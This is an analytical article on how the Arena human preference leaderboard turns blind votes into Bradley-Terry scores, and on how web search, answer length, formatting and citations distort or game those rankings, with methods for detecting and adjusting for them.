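# Gaming human preference leaderboards through web search, tuning and uneven sampling, and how to detect it

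## How blind votes become a ranking, and what would count as gaming it

A human preference leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare two answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became the company LMArena, and is now called Arena. Its main table, Text Arena, covers general chat. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models there, based on 9,241,799 votes. Separate tables cover coding, images, video, AI agents and models with web search (Search Arena).

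*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, pointed out that the fixed questions in ordinary tests can leak into training data, and that many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Votes on fresh questions avoid both problems. But a vote records only which answer somebody preferred, and people can prefer a model's answer for reasons that have little to do with how well the model reasons.

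### From a prompt to a score

The procedure has changed little since the research group LMSYS introduced the site in its 2023 post *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can go on chatting with both before voting for one, calling a tie, or marking both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle. Most are short, with conversations averaging 1.3 turns across the roughly 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues analysed. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count, and some competitors are unreleased models under codenames.

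Arena discards some votes before it computes the rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two filters from July 2025. One keeps only some of the votes on prompts that many people submit word for word, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4%.

What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

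P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two strengths are equal, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards one as A's lead in strength grows. The formula uses only the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the probabilities.

Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, meaning it finds the set of strengths under which the votes cast would have been most probable. It also weights battles so that pairs the site shows often do not dominate. Suppose A beats B in 60 battles out of 100, B beats C in 60 out of 100, and A and C have never met. The fit then makes the gap between A and C twice the gap between A and B, and predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time. Now suppose A and C meet 100 times and split the battles evenly. No set of three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the fit matches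 each model's total number of wins but none of the individual pairings. It now gives A about a 53% chance of beating B, B about a 53% chance of beating C, and A about a 57% chance of beating C.

Arena originally used Elo ratings instead, the chess system that moves points from loser to winner after every game. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain that if competitors have fixed true strengths, a single fit to all the votes converges to those strengths, but a running Elo score does not.

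The published numbers still look like chess ratings. If A wins a share p of decisive votes, meaning votes that are not ties, its lead in points is

400·log10(p/(1−p))

A 17-point lead therefore corresponds to winning about 52.4% of decisive votes, a 100-point lead to about 64%, and a 200-point lead to about 76%. In November 2026, only 34 points separated the top fifteen models on Text Arena, from 1,527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon down to 1,493. With that gap, the top model would be expected to win about 55% of decisive votes against the fifteenth.

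Ties slightly complicate the conversion of votes into a ranking. Chiang and colleagues let the outcome of a battle take any value from 0 to 1, so a tie can fall in the middle, and Arena's default table includes ties. Counting them pulls the models' scores closer together. When Arena leaves them out, roughly a quarter of the votes disappear and the gap between first and fifth place widens from 22 points to 27.

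Each score also has a margin of error. In one recent version of the default table, the leader scored 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779. Arena converts these margins into a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The leader's spread ran from 1st to 3rd, but the tenth-placed model's ran from 4th to 21st, so the plain rank, which companies tend to quote, is much less precise than it looks.

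### What the arithmetic takes for granted

A ranking that gives each competitor one strength cannot represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also averages over subjects. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on thirty prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, a lead of nearly 600 points, and 53.3% on film recommendations, a lead of about 23 points. An overall score weights such leads by how often visitors ask about each subject, so it will understate a difference in reasoning ability when most of their requests need little reasoning.

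Chiang and colleagues define the scores as the set of strengths that best fits the votes under the Bradley-Terry formula, with every pair of models counting equally. Their error bars stay valid even if the formula is wrong, but this doesn't establish what the scores measure.

The Bradley-Terry model also requires that strengths stay constant while the votes come in and that nothing else favours either side in a battle. In sport, home advantage is the familiar violation, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package for fitting such models, includes an extra term for it. Violations on Arena are harder to see. A developer may swap the model behind an unchanged name, or a week of heavy news may favour models with fresh information.

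Finally, a chain of battles must, at minimum, connect every pair of models. If the models were split into two halves that never met, adding 100 points to every model in one half would not change the prediction for any battle fought, so the votes could not place the two halves on a common scale. Chiang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every pair has some chance of meeting.

### Three things a score might measure

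People who cite an Arena score usually have one of three quantities in mind, and they rarely say which.

One is how well the underlying model reasons through a problem, using what it has learned and the information it is given. Another is how useful the whole answering system is, including its tools, hidden instructions and surrounding software. The last is what Arena's voters like.

The votes directly measure only one of the three, the voters' taste. To begin testing how well that taste reflects quality, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge again, blind, a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall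 to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The agreement is respectable, but the battles set a strong model against clearly weaker ones, where the better answer should be easy to spot. The researchers also expect Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of other users.

Voters may have little basis for agreeing on which answer to an open-ended question is better. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports a study in which four motivated computer science students rated answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and scored reasoning, organisation and other qualities separately. Their agreement never rose above 27, and sometimes fell below zero, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

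Arena's rules do not clearly separate models from systems. Its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts listings to "foundation models", but it accepts a model that the public can reach only through a service such as the Gemini app or ChatGPT, which adds instructions and tools. The coding table has also listed GPT-5.5 with the label "codex-harness". A harness is software that lets a model run commands and edit files, so that entry is openly a system.

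The difference between model and system matters most for web search. Suppose a visitor asks who won last night's match, and a search-augmented model, which can fetch web pages while it answers, is paired with a model that can't. The first gives the score, while the second apologises or guesses. Nearly every voter will prefer the model with search, but the vote carries no information about which model reasons better. This makes search a confound for somebody comparing reasoning, meaning something other than the quality of interest that differs between the two models and affects votes. The same vote is good evidence for somebody choosing an assistant, because finding the answer is what an assistant is for.

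Even a small share of such prompts could change the ranking. Suppose two models reason equally well, but only one searches the web. If one prompt in ten depends on recent facts, and the searching model wins 80% of those battles and half of the rest (the numbers are invented), it wins 53% overall, a lead of about 21 points. In the November 2026 table, an extra 21 points would have moved the tenth-place model above the second-place one.

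Arena has kept a separate Search Arena since August 2025, and some models now appear on both leaderboards. GPT-6 Astra, for example, joined Text Arena in September 2026 and Search Arena a month later. Older entries on Text Arena are harder to classify. It still lists two versions of Reka Flash, a small model from February 2024, and labels one "Online", which presumably means it has web access. The online version ranks 340th and the plain one 345th, but models around those positions have rank spreads of a dozen places or more, so the five-place gap doesn't show whether web access made a difference.

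### Gaming and confounding

Companies have reasons to care about small differences in rank. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's chief scientist cited a high Arena result as proof that a new model had succeeded, and that the makers of several automatic benchmarks defend them by showing how closely their results track Arena's. Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Many of the customers are developers whose models Arena ranks. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

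Gaming here means deliberately trying to raise a model's rank without improving what the rank is supposed to measure. The crudest way is to cast votes for one's own model regardless of quality. Zhao and colleagues showed that a developer could recognise its own model's answers with about 90% accuracy or better from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and could then vote for them every time. In a simulation on 55,000 real Arena votes, turning 10% of them into votes of this kind raised Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th place to 29th. A developer can also tune the model to voters' preferences. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

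A confound can distort a ranking without anyone intending it. In the same simulation, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, as if from visitors who clicked without reading, and the same Mistral model dropped from 36th to 41st. Arena has found subtler confounds in its own data. In March 2026 it began converting a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through, and found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry formula, to estimate its size and keep it out of the models' strength estimates. Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, works in the same way.

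This kind of correction requires knowing which battles the tilt affected, but not anyone's motives. Arena records which answer it put on the left, but the votes alone don't show whether a developer's system looked something up before answering.

The size of an advantage also doesn't show whether it was deliberate. A developer who gives every customer web search and enters that same product on Arena has improved the product without gaming the leaderboard, even though the score is now a poor guide to reasoning. If the developer turns search on only for the Arena version, the votes may be the same, but this is gaming on any of the three readings because voters are choosing a system the public cannot get. Arena's policy partly addresses this by requiring a developer who wants a score published at an early release on Arena to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends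 to release. Arena removes the model from the table if the two differ. The policy does not require developers to disclose which tools a model used.

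## Web search: Bard in 2024 and the same Gemini model with and without it in 2025

Bard, the Google chatbot that later became the Gemini app, entered Arena's ranking in second place in late January 2024. It had live access to the web. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* (2024) reproduced the table, with only GPT-4 Turbo above Bard and two older versions of GPT-4 just below it. Gemini Pro, the language model behind Bard, also appeared under its own name, with the version Google offered to developers in ninth place and an earlier version in twelfth.

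Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* listed scores of 1,249 for GPT-4 Turbo, 1,215 for Bard, and 1,122 and 1,114 for the two plain Gemini Pro entries. Bard's 93-point lead over the developer version (1,122) corresponds to winning about 63% of decisive votes against it.

Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) warned that Bard's position could still shift because it had only about 3,000 votes, against up to 30,000 for the GPT-4 models. But 3,000 votes give a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so although Bard's second place was in some doubt, it was almost certainly ahead of the developer version.

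### Three differences and one number

The two entries differed in the model itself as well as in web access. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, credited Bard's rise to a new version that he called "Gemini Pro-scale". He did not explain the name, but The Decoder guessed that it meant a larger model.

The third difference was everything else Google had added to the model. A consumer chatbot usually runs with hidden instructions about tone, length and layout, and sometimes has extra training for conversation. Developer versions come with less of this because customers write their own instructions. At least one commenter at the time complained that the developer version of Gemini Pro often opened with a single sentence, or even a single word. Voters may well reject such an answer, even from a capable model.

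The 93-point gap has three possible causes, and the scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed. To use invented numbers, search could have added 80 points, the new model 10 and the product instructions 3, or search could have added 5, the new model 60 and the product instructions 28. The effects may not simply add up, since a better model could write better search queries and make better use of the pages it finds.

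To separate the three causes fully, Google would have had to enter eight versions, one for each combination of old or new model, search on or off, and Bard's instructions or none. Even one extra entry, the new model run through the developer service without search or Bard's instructions, would have shown how much of the rise came from the model. The Decoder noted that no other benchmark results for the new model were available, so nobody could use other tests to find out either.

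None of this broke Arena's rules. The policy LMSYS (2024) published that spring explicitly allowed models "available as a service" and gave Bard and GPT-4 with browsing as examples. Arena ranked them alongside models that answered from training alone. The public could also use Bard for free, so the voters were judging a real product.

People can go wrong by reading the product's score as a score for the model. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, said he was pleased that the free version of Bard had climbed so high, and suggested that Gemini Ultra, a larger model not yet released, might do better still. That is a sensible forecast for Bard running Ultra, but applying it to Ultra alone assumes that Bard came second because of its model, rather than the search or the instructions.

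### The same model with search on and off

A later Gemini model allowed a cleaner comparison in 2025. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a new tab on the Arena website where every regular competitor could search the web. The tab opened on 18 March 2025 and in seven weeks gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine. No unreleased models took part, and no developer saw the data early.

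To check the votes, three experts judged 100 of the battles again. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chiang and colleagues found higher agreement on the general ranking, where the pairings were easier to judge. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted from it.

For the experiment, the researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which can call Google Search as a tool, in two places.

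In Text Arena, the Gemini model with search competed only against the same model without search. The researchers switched off inline citations, the links a search model normally places in its text, so that voters would not favour an answer for its links. This design holds the model constant, which nobody had done for Bard. It measures the effect of having search available, whether or not the model used it for a particular answer.

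In Search Arena, the version without search met the regular competitors, all of which had search.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 544 | 315 |
| Votes for the model with search | 143 | 126 |
| Votes for the model without search | 156 | 90 |
| Ties | 245 | 99 |
| Lead of search on decisive votes | −15 points | +58 points |
| 95% interval for that lead | −55 to +24 | +12 to +107 |

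The vote counts come from Miroyan and colleagues, and the leads and intervals are calculated from those counts using the conversion Arena uses for its scores.

### What the Text Arena result rules out

Miroyan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.244 for Text Arena and conclude that the two versions perform comparably there. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if voters had no preference. The reported value matches a one-sided test, which counts only results that lean the same way as the data. If 299 voters had each tossed a fair coin, search would have received 143 votes or fewer about 24% of the time. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction and gives about 0.49.

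The Search Arena value, 0.009, also matches a one-sided test, and its two-sided equivalent is about 0.017. The one-sided tests check whether search did worse in Text Arena and better in Search Arena. A one-sided test is legitimate when researchers fix the direction before they see the data. Here the direction follows whichever side was ahead, so the two-sided values are safer. The Search Arena result is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Miroyan and colleagues have published the Text Arena battles and their analysis code, so anyone can rerun these tests.

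The Text Arena votes are consistent with anything from a 55-point loss to a 24-point gain from search, so the high p-value does not show that search made no difference. On the November 2026 table, a loss of 55 points would have dropped the leader out of the top fifteen. The experiment rules out a very large advantage for search among Text Arena's voters, at least for this model and with the citations hidden.

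Arena's default table includes ties, which make the likely effect on a published score somewhat smaller. Almost half of the Text Arena battles ended in a tie. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the model with search scores about 8 points lower, with an interval from −30 to +13.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude in their summary that adding search does not hurt a model in ordinary chat and might even help it. The claim of no harm is stronger than the votes support, because they lean slightly against search and are consistent with a loss large enough to matter to any developer.

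In another test in the same paper, Miroyan and colleagues ran several Gemini models with and without search on two fixed benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions with known answers, and ArenaHard-v2 has difficult prompts from Text Arena, with a language model as the judge. Search raised accuracy on SimpleQA to around 90% but lowered scores on ArenaHard-v2. This suggests that the small deficit in Text Arena could be more than noise, though it doesn't prove that search loses votes on hard prompts, because an automatic judge may rate answers differently from human voters.

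### A different set of opponents in Search Arena

The Search Arena comparison changes the model as well as the tool, so the result is less clear than search's 58-point lead suggests. For example, Gemini without search may have lost to one of Perplexity's models with search because Perplexity's model was better at answering.

The rest of the Search Arena data indicates the direction of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tied for first place, with an average win rate of 66.7% against the other search models. Without search, it won only 41.7% of decisive votes against nearly the same opponents. Taken at face value, these figures imply that removing search lowered the model's score by 160 to 180 points, depending on how the average treats ties.

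That estimate is rough, because the 315 battles may have included a larger share of strong opponents than the average does. But even if every opponent had been as strong as Perplexity's best model, which scored level with Gemini with search, Gemini with search would have won about half of the battles, and the whole 58-point deficit would still be due to losing search. On these figures, the change of opponents makes search look less valuable than it was.

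The search models in this half of the experiment kept their citations, while Gemini without search had none. Voters on Search Arena tended to favour answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. Some of the search models' advantage may therefore come from how their answers look, and the votes do not show how much.

The lead for search was about 74 points larger in Search Arena than in Text Arena, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. But the two leads aren't directly comparable, because the opponents, the citations and the prompts all changed between the two settings. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the same pair of Gemini models in both arenas, showing citations in some battles and hiding them in others.

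### Where search helped

The overall totals combine prompts where search could hardly matter with prompts where it could decide the battle. Miroyan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the prompts into nine categories by what the user wanted. They checked 150 of its labels against human ones, and agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In Text Arena, voters preferred the search version for factual lookups, which are requests for one specific fact, such as who invented lambda calculus (p = 0.012). They also leaned towards it for information synthesis, which means summarising facts from several sources (p = 0.095). They leaned towards the version without search for text processing, such as translating or rephrasing a passage (p = 0.077). Requests for analysis, creative writing and practical guidance produced many ties.

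Search Arena showed the same pattern on the two kinds of factual prompt. The preference for search was much stronger there on lookups (p = 0.000058) than on information synthesis (p = 0.092). Ties were less common in every category.

These p-values need some discounting. If the researchers calculated them in the same way as the overall ones, the two-sided p-value for lookups in Text Arena is about 0.024. The experiment also tested eight categories (the ninth, "other", holds prompts with no clear purpose), which makes it more likely that one would stand out by luck. If search made no difference in any category, eight independent tests would still have about an 18% chance of producing at least one two-sided p-value of 0.024 or lower.

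With a strict correction for eight tests, the Text Arena result on lookups would therefore not be significant. That seems too harsh, because lookups are where one would expect search to help before seeing any votes, and the Search Arena result remains significant under any reasonable correction. The evidence for an effect on lookups is good, but the evidence for an effect on text processing is weak, since the only support is one borderline value in one setting, and nobody would have picked that category in advance.

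Miroyan and colleagues also tried to find out what voters were responding to. They had language models propose differences between the answers with and without search, then check how often each difference appeared. On information synthesis in Text Arena, 80% of the answers with search contained precise data, names or technical terms, against 62% of those without. On lookups, 54% of the answers with search gave exact dates, numbers or similar details, against 41% of those without. On text processing, 74% of the answers without search used lists and headings, against 56% of those with it.

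These differences make sense, but the samples were small and all three could be due to chance (p = 0.18, 0.26 and 0.10). The last one also shows that turning on search can change how a model formats its answers. If voters prefer lists, a search model can lose votes because of its formatting rather than what it found on the web.

### How the mix of prompts changes the ranking

If search helps on some prompts and slightly hurts on others, its overall effect depends on how often each kind comes up. Let q be the share of prompts that are factual lookups, w₁ the search model's win rate on those, and w₂ its win rate on everything else. Its overall win rate is then

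q·w₁ + (1 − q)·w₂

Suppose a search model wins 70% of decisive votes on lookups and 48% on everything else. These figures are invented but match the direction of the Text Arena results. The table shows the effect of changing only the mix of prompts.

| Share of lookups | Overall win rate | Lead of the search model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 1 point |
| 25% | 53.5% | 24 points |
| 50% | 59.0% | 63 points |
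| 61% | 61.4% | 81 points |

Below about 9%, the search model falls behind. At 50%, its lead is almost twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The two models and the voters' preferences within each kind of prompt are the same in every row.

The table's figures of 61% for Search Arena and 25% for Text Arena come from Miroyan and colleagues, who took 100 prompts from each and had a language model judge how many asked for current facts about real people, events or products. This group is broader than factual lookups, which made up only 19.3% of Search Arena prompts. It also includes requests for things like laptop-buying advice, because those also need current facts. Text Arena had far more requests for programming help (23% against 8%), creative writing (20% against 5%) and step-by-step solutions to puzzles or technical problems (21% against 4%).

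Some of this difference comes from the website. People who open a tab labelled search ask questions that need searching, while Text Arena's visitors usually assume the models answer from memory. If those visitors came to expect web access, they would presumably ask about current events more often, and a model with search would gain points without improving.

Arena's own decisions can also change the mix of prompts. In May 2026 Arena began counting battles that it had created partway through ordinary chats, and noted that their prompts were longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. That should slightly reduce the share of lookups in Text Arena. According to a help page from that February (Arena, 2026), a feature called Auto-Mode sends each prompt to the part of the site that suits it unless the visitor turns it off. Arena does not say there whether Auto-Mode can choose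 web search. If it can, it would move questions about current events out of Text Arena, and any search model still there would lose part of its advantage.

The 25% figure also allows a rough check on Bard's 93-point lead over the developer version. Suppose that a quarter of prompts in January 2024 needed current facts, and that the two were otherwise equal. If Bard had won every battle on those prompts, it would have won 62.5% overall, a lead of 89 points. If it had won a more realistic 80% of them, its lead would have been about 53 points.

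This suggests that a good part of Bard's lead came from the new model or the product instructions. The calculation is not conclusive, because the mix of prompts may have been different in early 2024, the 25% comes from a sample of only 100, and search could also have helped on prompts outside this group. The 2025 experiment suggests the same, since search added at most about 24 points in Text Arena, but it tested a different model more than a year later. Search probably gave Bard some but not all of its lead.

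### Giving a search model more to read

Perplexity and OpenAI let developers choose how much web material a model receives before it answers, a setting they call search context size. Miroyan and colleagues entered some models in Search Arena at both the medium and high settings.

Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its battles on average at the high setting and 57.6% at the medium setting (p < 0.01). The high setting scored 30 points more on the Search Arena scale. Both settings used the same underlying model, so a developer could gain those 30 points by changing one option and presumably paying for the extra material.

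The same change did much less for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its high setting scored 8 points above its medium one, and the difference in win rates was not statistically significant. A third version, which also received the user's location, scored slightly lower than the high setting without it.

It is also unclear whether better facts explain sonar-pro's gain. The high setting led by 18 points on lookups and information synthesis and by 37 on all other prompts. If better facts were the reason, the lead should have been larger on lookups and synthesis, but scores for these smaller groups of prompts are less precise, so the difference may be due to chance. The high setting also produced longer answers with more citations, and voters on Search Arena liked both.

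Two entries built on the same model can therefore differ by 30 points because one read more web pages, and a reader who sees only the scores could easily mistake the higher-scoring entry for a smarter model.

### How Arena separates search from text now

Search Arena began as a tab on Arena's older website. *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference* (King, Miroyan and Wu, 2025) announced its move to the main website, where it started with seven models from five companies. By 25 February 2026 it had 22 models and 247,944 votes, and Arena (2026) described it as a ranking of models "with integrated web search".

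Every model in this table can search, so web access no longer gives any of them an advantage. In the 2025 data, ten search models all scored between 89% and 93% on a sample of 500 SimpleQA questions, but their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. Voters were clearly judging more than whether a model could find a fact. Win rates correlated more closely with results on ArenaHard-v2 (0.84) than with results on SimpleQA (0.58), although ten models are too few to measure either correlation precisely.

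The separation relies mainly on visitors. According to Arena's *How It Works*, they should select the right tool before submitting a prompt. If a visitor asks about this morning's news but forgets to select the globe icon, the question goes to Text Arena.

In September 2025, after a popular image model brought in many new visitors, Arena began removing image requests from the Text Arena data because text models cannot fulfil them. The changelog lists no similar filter for questions that need current information. Those questions do little harm if no model in Text Arena has search, but they become a problem if some models have it and others do not.

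Outsiders can't easily tell whether that ever happens. Until early 2026, the model names gave a good indication. GPT-5.2 appeared as "gpt-5.2" in Text Arena and "gpt-5.2-search" in Search Arena, and Google's search versions carried the word "grounding", its term for basing answers on search results. Then the labels largely disappeared. According to Arena's changelog, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 joined Search Arena in April 2026 under the same names as in Text Arena. A multi-agent version of Grok had joined both leaderboards in March, also under a single name.

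Arena presumably turns search off when these models compete in Text Arena, but neither its policy nor its FAQ confirms this. Arena's October 2026 policy has no rule about search or other tools in Text Arena. It also accepts models offered only through an app, so a present-day equivalent of Bard would meet the written conditions for being ranked in Text Arena. However, Arena keeps a separate table for search, which suggests that it would now list such a model there instead.

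The policy on product instructions is similar. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, said that developers could choose the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's question. The October version no longer includes that sentence, but it doesn't prohibit custom instructions.

Arena now has another separate table, for models that do more than search. Its *Product Changelog* dates the launch of Agent Mode, in which models use tools to carry out longer tasks, to 4 June 2026, and the Agent Arena ranking opened the same day. Developers now have a proper place to enter a whole system, but this does not settle what a model may use in Text Arena.

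In February 2026 Arena added a Google image model to its text-to-image ranking with "[web-search]" after its name. Arena could easily use the same label on Text Arena and state that unlabelled models have no web access, so that readers could see which scores might include an advantage from search.

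## Length, formatting and citations: adjusting scores for how answers look

A label can show that a model had web access, but not how many points that access added to its score. Length and formatting are easier to adjust for because they are visible in every answer. Arena can measure them and use the votes to estimate how much they help a model win.

In the summer of 2024, Text Arena's ranking did not match many users' experience of the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that users often said was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published that August, attributed much of the mismatch to presentation. Voters liked the long answers full of headings, bold type and lists that some models wrote. The post introduced style control to correct for this.

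### How style control works

For each battle, LMSYS measures four things in both answers: the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. It then turns each pair of measurements into a relative difference:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum measures the difference in the answers' lengths relative to their combined length. A 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which are nearly the same length, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other.

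LMSYS then normalises these differences to compare the effects of different features. Normalising usually means dividing each difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between battles. The conversions into points below assume that LMSYS did this.

Finally, the normalised differences z₁ to z₄ go into the Bradley-Terry formula next to the strengths a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

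Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much voters reward that feature. The coefficients are the same for every model, and Arena estimates them together with the strengths by maximum likelihood. If two answers have the same length and formatting, all four differences are zero and only the strengths matter. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers looked like its own.

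An example with invented numbers and length as the only feature shows how the fit separates the two effects. Suppose a wordy model V and a terse model T meet in 1,000 decisive battles. In 500 of them, their answers are equally long, and V wins 52%. In the other 500, V writes 600 tokens and T writes 200, and V wins 64%. Overall, V wins 58%, which gives it a 56-point lead in an ordinary ranking.

When the answers are equally long, length can't explain V's wins, so V's lead in strength is ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08, or 14 points. In the other battles, the relative difference in length is 400/800 = 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.25, then z = 2. The log-odds of a V win there are ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575, and subtracting the 0.08 for strength leaves 0.495 for length. Dividing that by z gives a γ of about 0.25. Style control cuts V's lead from 56 points to 14 and attributes the other 42 to length.

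This only works because the difference in length varied. If V had always written three times as much as T, their battles alone could not separate strength from length. Arena would then have to estimate γ from battles between other models and assume that voters reward extra length equally, whichever model wrote it.

### What moved in August 2024

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone.

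| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than the other three features. When all four were fitted together, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of the time, as if its model had a 43-point lead. Using one standard deviation more lists had the same effect as a lead of only 5 points.

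The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when LMSYS left length out of the fit. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the fit, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length. The same can happen with any feature missing from the fit.

Five models tied for sixth place before style control, and afterwards they ranked between 4th and 18th. Claude 3 Opus, an older model in the same table, rose further than any of them.

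| Model | Plain rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same. It gained mainly relative to the models that fell. On hard prompts, which Arena ranks separately, it moved from 4th to 3rd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2nd to a tie for 1st on those prompts, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th.

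Adjusting for formatting changed some models' ranks more than the small formatting coefficients would suggest. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it eight. A coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference in formatting. The change in a model's score also depends on how unusual its formatting is, and Opus presumably used very little.

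The new ranking was closer to what users had been saying, which is weak evidence that it was more accurate. LMSYS did not test whether the adjusted scores agreed with expert judgements better than the unadjusted scores did.

Voters on a rival leaderboard to Arena also prefer long answers. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs the leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how verified users, most with a university degree, compare two answers during their ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining 13% were presumably ties. When Scale AI adjusted for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

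### Style control on Arena today

Style control began as an option. A copy of the leaderboard table on Hugging Face from around April 2025 lists the plain rank first and the style-controlled rank second.

Arena now appears to apply style control to Text Arena by default. In August 2025 Arena announced that Search Arena would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there, an exception that only makes sense if other leaderboards were using style control. More evidence comes from a dataset of its leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026. A user, andreferretti, complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that the data was missing a Gemini model in the top ten on Arena's website. Arena's maintainer added the model and did not dispute that the two rankings should match.

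Readers can also change what a ranking adjusts for. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes a "Corrections" menu among the leaderboard's filters, which presumably includes style control. Because the default has changed, Text Arena scores from 2024 and 2026 may measure different things, even apart from changes in voters and opponents.

In December 2025 LMArena released the code that produces its rankings, including the part that adjusts for style. Anyone can run the code on the votes LMArena has published, add another feature to the style adjustment and see which models change rank.

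### Citations in Search Arena

Answers in Search Arena also contain citations, which Miroyan and colleagues added to the Bradley-Terry model the same way LMSYS had added length. The last column converts their coefficients into points for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58 |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 27 |
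| Number of citations | 0.209 | 36 |
| Citations that support the claim | about 0.29 | 50 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | about 0.27 | 47 |
| Citations that contradict the claim | not significant | |

Voters rewarded length less than half as much on factual lookups as overall. This makes sense, because someone who asks when a painter finished a picture wants a short answer. A single length coefficient for all prompts would therefore take too many points from a wordy model on lookups and too few on other requests. For this reason, Arena's decision to drop style control as the default for search was reasonable, although the same problem must exist to some degree in Text Arena.

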